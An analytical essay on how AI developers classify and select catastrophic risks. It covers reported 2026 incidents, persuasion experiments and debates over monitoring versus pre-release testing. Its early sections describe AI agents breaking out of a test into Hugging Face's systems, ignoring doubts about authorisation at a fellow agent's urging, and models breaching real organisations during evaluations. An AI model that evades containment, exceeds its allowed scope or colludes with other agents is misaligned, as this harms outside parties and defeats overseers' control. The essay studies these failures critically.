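Later evidence suggests that the agents were more aware of what they were doing than early accounts implied. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have thought of their actions as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the reasoning that OpenAI published a month later, one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be outside the scope of its task, but also that it served the goal. Another recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm and paused, but a fellow agent told it to proceed and set a six-minute deadline. These passages don't prove malice, and an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour. But misunderstanding alone doesn't adequately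 explain the attack, so clearer instructions alone would probably not have prevented it.

Google DeepMind would classify this as misalignment, because the models circumvented oversight and no outside threat actor was using them. It also clearly fits OpenAI's definition of loss of control, since the agents evaded their developer's controls. It is less certain that they committed one of the crimes OpenAI names. They copied private data, but lawyers might dispute whether that is theft, because the owner still has the original.

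The closest match to this intrusion in Anthropic's policy is the threshold for misaligned systems. The agents showed that they could pursue a goal and get around controls, and they gained administrator access to part of a major AI company's infrastructure, which is where Anthropic expects the danger to appear. But the policy covers irreversible sabotage, which Anthropic says would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. Hugging Face disclosed this intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20. The episode is evidence that models may be able to do what the threshold describes, but it is not an example of the catastrophic sabotage itself.

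OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Stronger containment of the test would have been enough if security had been the only problem, but OpenAI also had to ask why its training had produced agents that looked for weaknesses in the containment.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

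After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three models, one of them internal, breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, and that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems.

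Anthropic intended to measure the models' abilities, not to attack anyone outside the tests. It is harder to establish what the models were trying to do, and the right category depends on that. A fire brigade might train by breaking down doors in an empty building. If an instructor writes the wrong address on the order and the crew breaks into someone's home while doing what it was told, that would be an accident. If the crew sees a family at dinner and breaks the door down anyway, it has gone beyond what its instructor wanted.

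If a model believed a real company was part of the exercise, the mistake lies in how people set up the test, and a better-aligned model might have done the same thing. But a model that recognised the company as real and continued was misaligned, regardless of the mistake that gave it the opportunity.

Neither Google DeepMind's definition of misuse nor its misalignment category covers the accident well, because there is no threat actor and the model need not have any dangerous tendency. Anthropic's threshold does not cover it either, since the breaches did not involve catastrophic sabotage. OpenAI's definition might, because it depends on what the model did autonomously and does not require the model to be misaligned. OpenAI mentions accidents only in its category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

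The table shows the likely classification of each case by kind of risk. It leaves out severity because none of the three came near the level of harm that these documents treat as catastrophic.

| Case | What people intended | Google DeepMind | Anthropic's voluntary policy | OpenAI's compliance framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported 2025 | The operators wanted to steal secrets | Misuse | No matching threshold | Cyber offence, possibly loss of control |
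| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Staff wanted attacks inside an isolated test | Misalignment | Closest to misaligned systems, but not irreversible | Loss of control |
| Anthropic's test breaches, disclosed July 2026 | Staff wanted to measure abilities | Misalignment if the model knew the target was real, otherwise no clear category | Closest to misaligned systems if the model knew, otherwise none | Loss of control, if the model evaded control or its conduct amounted to a listed crime |

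Critch and Russell's questions group the incidents differently, if applied to smaller events than the ones they had in mind. The espionage is state weaponisation. The two sets of test breaches resemble the leaked prototype because the tests' creators did not expect the tests to affect the outside world, but this comparison fails if they had good reason to expect it.

### Negligence and indifference

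OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about agents using the board to move through the network, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. For example, one agent received a reward for copying a program it was supposed to recreate.

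A critic of the two-way split would object that "unintended" is too kind a word for harm that follows such warnings. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, divides states of mind more finely, distinguishing between acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. A reckless person consciously disregards a serious risk, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Suppose the waterworks model had overdosed the chlorine in one test out of a thousand. A developer who saw that result and released the model anyway to meet a launch date would be reckless, and one who never read the test results would be negligent. A framework that recognises only misuse and misalignment would put both cases in the same category as a failure that nobody could have foreseen.

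Whether OpenAI was negligent is harder to judge than the list of warnings suggests. According to OpenAI, the leaders who responded to a security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. They blocked a known route to greater access, and the company rebuilt the affected server before continuing the tests. The signs form a pattern in hindsight, but different people saw different parts of it. A critic could reply that a company testing how well models can break into computers should have someone responsible for putting those parts together.

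Defenders of the split usually say that it is meant for choosing safeguards, not assigning blame. The waterworks needs a cap on the chlorine dose whether its supplier was careless or unlucky. Prosecutors, courts and regulators can decide who is at fault, and they have powers to obtain evidence that a company's risk team may have reason to avoid writing down. In August 2026, Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the intrusion, and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents.

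This defence works for assigning blame but not for preventing harm, because preventing carelessness requires its own safeguards. A company can require staff to stop a test when an alert shows agents acting outside their limits. It can have someone other than the test's designers confirm that the environment is closed, and it can check whether training rewards models for succeeding by forbidden means. A team that lists only malicious users and misaligned models might overlook these measures, which guard against its own errors.

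Developers have some rules for their own conduct, though they usually put them under governance instead of treating carelessness as a source of risk. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the main procedures, but that review does not judge whether the results were safe. Since the intrusion, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. A separate category for failures by the developer would make it easier to see whether the company had looked for them, though these measures do not require splitting unintended harm in two.

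Wilful indifference is harder to address because the people who decide whether to add a safeguard have chosen to accept the harm. Better classification cannot change their minds, but it can make their choice visible if the company must record which risks it knew about and why it went ahead. Anthropic promises to explain in its Risk Reports whether, and why, it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. If one of those risks later caused harm, outsiders could compare what happened with what the company had known and decided beforehand.

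## How developers decide which risks to include

Severity is only one of five conditions that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets for the risks the company tracks most closely. Nuclear weapons are not among those risks, even though a nuclear attack could kill far more people than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use other tests, which also require more than severity.

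### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI applies its criteria to capabilities, such as the ability to help with laboratory work. Under version 2 of the framework, it tracks a capability if the resulting risk is:

- Plausible: OpenAI can trace "a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI makes possible.
- Measurable: OpenAI has, or can create, tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
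- Severe: a "plausible threat model" in that area leads to harm above OpenAI's severity floor.
- Net new: the outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with existing tools and resources, such as those available in 2021, and without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or cannot avoid them for "lack of feasible measures to remediate".

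Under the novelty criterion, an old kind of harm counts as net new if AI would let different people cause it, or make it larger or cheaper to cause. But The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out that a capability must meet all five criteria. Even an enormous potential death toll therefore cannot make up for failing one of them.

OpenAI has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It measures them for every deployment that the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model reaches a threshold. It has also named five research categories, which could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria:

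- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, or performing differently in tests than in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources;
- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for these risks, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It sets no High or Critical thresholds for them.

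OpenAI gives two reasons for moving nuclear weapons to the research list. A builder would need fissile material and specialised equipment, which reduces the risk by making an attack harder to carry out. Much of the necessary expertise is also classified, but this only makes the risk harder to assess, because OpenAI cannot fully study how much a model would help. OpenAI still builds safeguards against dangerous questions about weapons and tests whether its models refuse them.

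OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement even though it expects the consequences to be "hard-to-predict". It worries that faster research could produce new dangers more quickly than its staff can find and control them. It can't measure that harm directly, but it can check whether a generational improvement in its models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The measurability criterion therefore requires a good test of the capability, even if nobody can estimate the damage well.

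### How other developers choose

OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's 2025 framework, which required an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta did not require measurability, so a catastrophic outcome that nobody knew how to test for could meet its conditions, while OpenAI would at most put it on the research list.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines its critical levels by the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm in those ways. For example, an attacker might find a flaw in a power grid's software and use it to take control of substations. If human attackers could already do everything except find the flaw, it would make sense to set the threshold at a model's ability to find it.

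This method does not require the harm to be sudden, but someone has to foresee a path to it. Google DeepMind also mentions "systematic risk identification" in describing its risk assessments, which could reveal new paths. Its Tracked Capability Levels are for less severe harm, whereas OpenAI uses "tracked" for the categories that get the closest attention.

The test in Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal legislation requires a risk to be severe, hard to reverse, and plausible in the near term. The risk need not be measurable or new, but "hard to reverse" can be stricter than OpenAI's last criterion. If a cyberattack froze bank payments for a week, people would feel the harm immediately, which is enough to meet OpenAI's criterion. Banks might then undo much of the damage, so the attack might fail Anthropic's test.

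### Three risks under OpenAI's criteria

The table applies OpenAI's criteria to a biological attack by a novice, a gradual decline in the reliability of public information, and mass unemployment. OpenAI has published no such assessment of the last two, so those entries are judgments based on the wording of the criteria.

| Criterion | Biological weapon | Decline of public information | Mass unemployment |
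|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, through a long chain of causes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes, by indirect tests | Probably not | Only in part |
| Severe | Yes | Only if enough deaths or losses follow | Yes, if lost wages count as damage |
| Net new | Yes, for a novice | Arguable | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

If a model helped a novice grow and release a known pathogen, the outcome would be net new because of who could cause it. States made biological weapons long before modern AI, but few novices could have done so with the tools of 2021.

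OpenAI cannot stage an attack to measure the risk, so its tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to the release. They include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory and check whether a model can use tools to order materials online. A model might do well on these tests without being able to guide a novice through the hands-on work, so OpenAI can add studies in real laboratories. An outbreak would take weeks to spread, but it would meet the last criterion if doctors had no feasible way to prevent mass deaths once it began.

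Suppose that over ten years, cheap machine-written articles and fake studies crowd out reliable ones, until most patients can no longer find out whether a medicine works. It is easy to describe how this could kill people, and deaths that happen gradually also count towards OpenAI's severity threshold. Spam and propaganda already existed in 2021, but AI could make them cheaper and more plentiful.

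The decline would be hard to measure. An evaluator can check whether a model writes a convincing fake study, but the result would not closely track the harm, which also depends on search engines, medical journals and the number of people publishing fakes. A cheap, mediocre model might even do more damage than an expensive, more capable one. The decline would probably also fail the last criterion, because it would take years, and publishers and search companies could adopt remedies such as records of where a text or image came from. If those remedies failed, the harm could count as irremediable, but by then the developer would have missed its chance to prepare.

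Whether mass unemployment is severe in OpenAI's sense depends on whether "economic damage" includes transfers from workers to employers. Suppose AI models replace 20 million office workers within five years, and each had earned $50,000 a year. The lost wages would come to $1 trillion a year, well above OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions. But employers would save the same amount, and total output might rise, so an economist could describe much of the loss as a transfer.

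Developers can measure how well a model performs office tasks, which makes unemployment easier to test for than the decline of public information. But unemployment also depends on prices, labour law and whether new jobs appear, so test scores alone are a poor guide to it. Unemployment most clearly fails the last criterion, because the layoffs would spread over several years and governments could respond with benefits, taxes and retraining.

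The decline of public information fails the criteria for inclusion because it is slow and hard to test for. Unemployment fails them mainly because it is slow and governments might be able to repair the damage. Neither of these gradual harms fails for being too small.

It makes sense to treat slow harms differently, because OpenAI uses the criteria to find risks that it should "prepare in advance" for. After a pathogen escapes, better safeguards on the model come too late for that outbreak, whereas a developer can follow employment figures and change course. This argument assumes that someone follows the figures and has the authority to act on them, but no one has that job under the framework because unemployment is in neither of OpenAI's lists.

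### What the frameworks cover

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a much longer list that sorts more than 1,600 risks from academic papers and research reports into 24 categories. They then applied affordance theory, the study of which actions an object makes possible and how strongly it steers people towards them. Under a document like OpenAI's framework, a company may be required, requested or merely allowed to evaluate a risk.

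| How strongly OpenAI's framework calls for work on the risk | Number of categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demands evaluation | 0 | None |
| Requests some evaluation | 3 | Cyberattacks and weapons; dangerous capabilities; governance failure |
| Requests some research | 3 | AI that pursues its own goals; lack of robustness; competitive dynamics |
| Only allows evaluation | 18 | Pollution of the information ecosystem; inequality and worse jobs; concentration of power; fraud |

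The "demands" row is empty because OpenAI's chief executive can bypass the framework's evaluations. The categories closest to the two gradual harms above are both in the bottom row.

The count of three out of 24 depends on how Coggins and colleagues matched the two documents. They counted governance failure as partly covered because OpenAI tests for self-improvement that could outpace its oversight. They included competitive dynamics because of a clause on when OpenAI may adjust its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous model. Someone else could reasonably have put both in the bottom row. Weapons are also only partly covered, since OpenAI tests for biological and chemical weapons but not for autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

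The figure can also make OpenAI look less careful than it is. All 24 categories have the same weight, so the welfare of AI systems counts as much as weapons that could kill thousands. OpenAI also tests for some risks that the framework does not prioritise. Coggins and colleagues note that it evaluated o3 and o4-mini for invented facts, unfair bias and other such problems. They studied only the Preparedness Framework, so their count includes only OpenAI's commitments in that document, and the company's other work may cover some of the gaps.

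Adding OpenAI's 2026 compliance framework would improve the count, because the framework includes harmful manipulation and loss of control. The repository's category for disinformation and influence at scale would then probably move out of the bottom row, though the category for inequality and worse jobs would probably stay there.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score for risk identification was 16 percent. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, since their frameworks tend to start from fixed categories such as cyberattacks and weapons. The scores measure written commitments, so a company that searches for new risks without promising to do so gets no credit.

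In the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to keep looking for "unknown-unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. Under version 2, it instead reviews the tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant. To be tracked, a newly discovered risk has to meet five criteria, including measurability, but a good test for it is unlikely to exist yet.

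### Should a risk have to be measurable?

The practical case for a short list is that each tracked category takes a lot of work. OpenAI has to maintain a threat model for it, build tests, run them before each covered release and design safeguards. Each extra category adds work to every covered release, and OpenAI releases models more often than it used to. A company that gave all 24 categories in the repository the same treatment might test all of them badly.

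Good tests also let a company act on its thresholds. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the rating triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. In November 2026, the company gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and released the model only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. If OpenAI's framework had a threshold for damage to public information but no test for such damage, the company could not tell whether a model had reached that threshold.

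OpenAI also points to its other policies, such as restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns and investigating covert influence operations. These policies can reduce harm, but a risk outside the framework has no capability threshold that requires OpenAI to put safeguards in place before a release.

Critics object that developers choose risks by how measurable they are rather than how important they are. Coggins and colleagues argue that a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, instantaneous, or irremediable. thezvi similarly objects that the framework applies only to specific, named things that a company can measure.

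Whether a risk can be measured also depends partly on what companies have chosen to study. OpenAI can measure biological capabilities because domain experts developed tests for each stage of making a weapon. If a company funds tests only for the risks it already tracks, the others will remain unmeasurable. OpenAI partly addresses this by promising to develop tests for its research categories, but these include only five capabilities.

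Developers sometimes leave out risks that they can measure. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion in 2025, although recent models had reached "medium" risk in the company's own tests.

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 supports the critics' point that a capability can cause trouble before a company has a reliable test for it. The agents' behaviour closely resembled long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, which OpenAI had put in its research categories because they did not meet the criteria for tracking. Having tests also does not guarantee that a company will judge a model correctly. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model that escaped and so was not running its monitoring on it.

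A better rule would be to include risks based on their severity and plausibility, and to use measurability to decide how to handle them. OpenAI already does something like this with sandbagging. If a model might be hiding its abilities, OpenAI proposes either finding a way to bring them out or assuming a conservative upper limit on them. Its compliance framework likewise covers harmful manipulation without using capability tiers.

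OpenAI could treat the decline of public information the same way, by committing to research and regular monitoring without inventing a threshold. This would lengthen the list of risks, but most of the extra work would fall outside the release process, so it need not take time from tests for biological weapons. Some critics would find this too weak, because research alone would never delay a release. But the commitment would make someone at the company responsible for the risk and give them a reason to develop the missing test.

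OpenAI could make this change in its planned rewrite of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite is planned because models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds and because most of the document dates from 2023. Neither reason concerns which risks belong on the list.

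## Persuasion and manipulation as a catastrophic risk

Persuasion is the only original risk category that OpenAI has removed entirely from its Preparedness Framework. It is also the category in developers' frameworks most closely related to elections and public debate, because a model that can change people's beliefs might also change how they vote.

### Persuasion, manipulation and harmful manipulation

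Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. A doctor who shows a hesitant patient the trial results for a vaccine is persuading. Manipulation gets around the other person's judgment, for instance by lying, inventing urgency or exploiting a fear. A doctor who falsely claims that only one dose is left is manipulating the patient, even if the vaccine is good for them. Some cases are harder to classify. A doctor who mentions only the favourable studies tells no lies, but the patient might still object on learning about the others.

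The frameworks use the term "harmful manipulation" for manipulation on a large scale. OpenAI's compliance framework describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". The European Code of Practice includes persuasion as a means of harmful manipulation, so an operation that used only true statements might still qualify.

These definitions call for different tests. Researchers only need to find out whether people changed their minds to measure persuasion, but to measure manipulation they must also examine how the model changed people's minds. Whether manipulation causes large-scale harm depends on who uses the model, on how many people, and for what purpose, and researchers can learn little about these factors in a laboratory.

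### OpenAI's changes of position

In the 2023 beta of its framework, OpenAI rated persuasion by the kind of human persuader a model could match. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of effort, such as a personal conversation or a polished podcast, and OpenAI's concern was that a model could supply it at almost no cost. It set four levels:

- Low: the model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
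- Medium: it matches typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- High: it matches a "country-wide change agent", a phrase OpenAI did not explain.
- Critical: it can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

The beta allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, so a high rating for persuasion could have blocked a release. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, predicting that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

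In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said the category did not meet the five criteria for inclusion, without saying which ones it failed, and that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It cited its work on technical standards and state legislation for showing where digital content comes from. Its research on long-range autonomy still covers part of the category, because it includes a model's ability to trick people when an attack requires it.

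Besides its usage rules and misuse investigations, OpenAI now relies on its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The company revised it on October 29, 2026, and one of the document's five central values is now human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions. But OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

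The removal divided experts. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Oren Etzioni, whose organisation TrueMedia offered tools against AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. A safety researcher at another organisation thought the change reasonable because he considered persuasion hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

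Some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the Code of Practice had made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final Code instead made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. This is probably why OpenAI returned to the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

Manipulation returned in a weaker form than the other three risks. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says that for manipulation it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach". Manipulation gets a short paragraph that calls the approach exploratory, while the other categories have tables with three tiers of capability. OpenAI has not set a level of persuasiveness at which it must add safeguards, and outsiders cannot predict when it would hold a model back.

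The Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, so their absence is hard to reconcile with the Code unless the fuller framework that OpenAI prepares for European regulators contains them. If it does not, the regulators could reasonably ask OpenAI why.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and the other developers

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Under the current version of its framework, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

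This wording requires a systematic effect, so a model that occasionally fooled someone would not meet it. The model must also change what people do, not just how they answer a questionnaire. The framework does not list the high-stakes contexts, though an election campaign or a rumour about a failing bank would be obvious candidates.

When a model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation, the company must prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept the argument before the company releases the model to outsiders. OpenAI has no such requirement for manipulation. But Google DeepMind calls its threshold exploratory, and it has no lower threshold for manipulation that would do significant but not severe harm, although it has one for weapons.

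The threshold covers only misuse, so it would not clearly apply to a model that manipulated its users without anyone instructing it to. If the model did so to escape human control, the separate threshold for misalignment might apply.

Google DeepMind recommends the same fairly modest security for the weights of models capable of manipulation as for those that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It says that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself, so the benefit of stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation. OpenAI makes a similar assumption in preferring to act after release.

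Anthropic covers harmful manipulation only in its compliance framework. Its voluntary policy has no threshold for persuasion, which the company considered too poorly understood in 2025 to include. Meta's 2025 framework, since replaced, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but not persuasion. xAI's definition of a catastrophic malicious use event would exclude a campaign to manipulate an election, however large.

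### What the experiments found

Anthropic's reason for leaving persuasion out has become less convincing, because researchers have since measured AI's persuasive ability in large randomised experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

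The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. Someone who went from 20 to 32 would still disagree, so this figure is not the percentage of people who switched sides. In a follow-up one month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

Some results contradict common fears. Letting the model tailor its arguments using information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Larger models were more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values, and raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

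Additional training could matter more than size. In one method, the chatbot drafted at least twelve possible replies, a second model predicted how much each would change the listener's mind, and the chatbot sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Frameworks that focus on the most capable models may therefore miss persuasive ones that people can run on a laptop.

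Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A campaign that trains a model only to change minds could therefore end up with one that misleads people, even if no one intended it. This finding is the closest these experiments come to measuring manipulation rather than persuasion.

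A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled people. In the first two of four experiments, human and AI persuaders argued for the same ten positions on British policy, while a control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The researchers tried to give the humans every advantage. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the positions they expected to argue best, and the top performers won up to £1,000.

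| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid research, plus practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

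The coaching tool let debaters see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They wrote longer messages and made about 50 percent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

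Speed explains much of the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A political campaign would still benefit from an AI that only matched elite debaters, because it could run thousands of copies of the slower AI at once for very little money. OpenAI was concerned about this kind of cheap persuasion in 2023.

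If OpenAI had kept its 2023 scale, these results would be hard to rate as medium, because that level describes models that match typical human writing or a randomly chosen person, and the AI systems did much better than random people. It is unclear whether they reached the high level, because nobody knows how persuasive a "country-wide change agent" is. They were far from the critical level, because agreeing with a policy after a debate is very different from acting against one's own interests.

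Stating an opinion in a survey can take little effort, so researchers have also tested whether AI changes what people do. In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour. In its petition experiment, the researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step. These results are more relevant than survey responses to Google DeepMind's threshold, which requires a change in behaviour. Google DeepMind's own research has concentrated on what makes manipulation by generative AI work, and the company says its threshold builds on that research.

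### From one conversation to an election

None of these experiments measured the probability that someone could use AI to steal an election. Suppose 10 million people vote and the leading candidate is ahead by 100,000. A manipulator backing the other candidate would have to switch just over 50,000 votes. Nobody knows how often a conversation with an AI would switch someone's vote, so assume it happens 5 percent of the time. If 40 percent of those switches last until polling day a month later, roughly the share of the effect on opinion that lasted in 2025, then 2 percent of the people reached would vote differently. The manipulator would need about 2.5 million conversations, one for every four voters.

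That would be difficult for an outside campaign. Participants in the experiments were paid, whereas most people would ignore a stranger's invitation to a nine-minute political chat. But millions of voters already talk to popular chatbots, some about politics, so an employee or intruder who secretly altered a chatbot's political answers would already have an audience. Preventing this would depend largely on the company's background checks and access restrictions.

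If the manipulator reached people in the last days before the vote, the effect would have little time to fade, and a million conversations would be enough at the same assumed rate. The experiments do not show whether months of daily conversations with the same chatbot would strengthen the effect, or whether people would grow used to the arguments and stop responding to them.

In a real campaign, voters also hear from the other side. If both parties used equally persuasive models, their efforts would partly cancel out, though the debate might become less accurate. The danger is greater if only one side has access to the best system. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such access could come to decide contests that now depend on people's motivation and skill. In the 2025 experiments, increasing a model's size made it only slightly more persuasive, which makes such a monopoly less likely. But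 additional training made models much more persuasive, so it could still give one side an advantage that its opponents do not know about.

Even after the vote, investigators would find it hard to establish who ran the campaign and whether it changed the result. Account records might identify the organisers. But a shift of half a percentage point is smaller than the usual error in opinion polls, so it could be impossible to prove that a candidate lost because of manipulation, or to clear a winner who was falsely accused of it.

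These obstacles make a catastrophe less likely than the headline results suggest, but they do not establish its probability. They also matter less in some situations than in others. Several would disappear in a close election with a short campaign and a population that relies on one chatbot. A framework could account for this by assessing particular situations, as Google DeepMind's reference to high-stakes contexts seems to allow, instead of measuring how persuasive a model is in general.

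### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

OpenAI argues that many risks from manipulation are "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring". The argument has some force, because a test of the model could not distinguish a health ministry from a fraudster if both asked for the same persuasive message about a vaccine. An influence operation is visible in the pattern of use, such as two hundred accounts with false names promoting the same candidate. The company can see that pattern in its records only after people start using the model.

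Persuasion also has good uses. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories, as Goldman and Kahn point out. A company that held back every persuasive model would lose these benefits. To release a model under that policy, it would probably have to make the model worse at explaining things, since the experiments found that facts and evidence persuade best.

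The main objection is that monitoring may reveal the manipulation too late. Closing a network of accounts the week after an election does not change the result. thezvi accepts that society and other parts of OpenAI should deal with ordinary persuasion, but thinks the beta's two highest levels describe abilities that the company cannot leave to society. He also argues that OpenAI should evaluate a risk long before it becomes a problem, because that is the purpose of a preparedness framework.

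The effects of an influence campaign can sometimes be reversed. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the intelligence services reported a covert campaign on social media, and Romania reran the election the following May. The court acted two days before the planned second round, so discovering the campaign a few days later could have made the decision much harder. Many Romanians also saw the annulment as an attack on democracy. A court can intervene this way only if it has the power and independence to do so and receives the evidence in time.

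Monitoring also has gaps in coverage. OpenAI can monitor its own products, but not a stolen copy of a model or an open-weight model on someone else's computer. An operator might also divide the work among several companies' chatbots so that each company sees only a harmless part. Testing one developer's model before release would not solve this problem either, but it could help the developer decide whether to publish the weights. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor most uses.

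Monitoring also depends on an earlier judgment about what a model can do. OpenAI had underestimated one of its models, and so was not monitoring it when it broke into Hugging Face. Afterwards, the company made a new form of monitoring mandatory when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to shape their behaviour. According to Constantin, the new system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. Because of that added cost, a company needs grounds for choosing which models and kinds of behaviour to monitor closely. For manipulation, a test before release could provide those grounds.

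The experiments show that such a test is possible. A developer could run a randomised trial with several thousand participants for each major model, and compare the results with those of skilled humans and earlier models. The trial would take longer than an automated test, but its cost would be small next to that of developing a leading model. The results would not predict the outcome of an election, and OpenAI could fairly say that they fail its measurability criterion, which requires a measure to "closely track" the severe harm. The company would still learn how much damage a successful influence operation could do with the model.

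It is therefore better to both test and monitor, and to use the test results to decide how strict the monitoring must be. If a new model persuaded people no better than its predecessor, existing controls would probably be enough. If it was far more persuasive than any human, the developer could delay its use in political products until after an approaching election, shorten its replies on contested questions, or require campaigns to prove who they are. A developer should rely much more on the test before publishing a model's weights, because it could not correct a mistake afterward.

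## Gradual harm to social institutions

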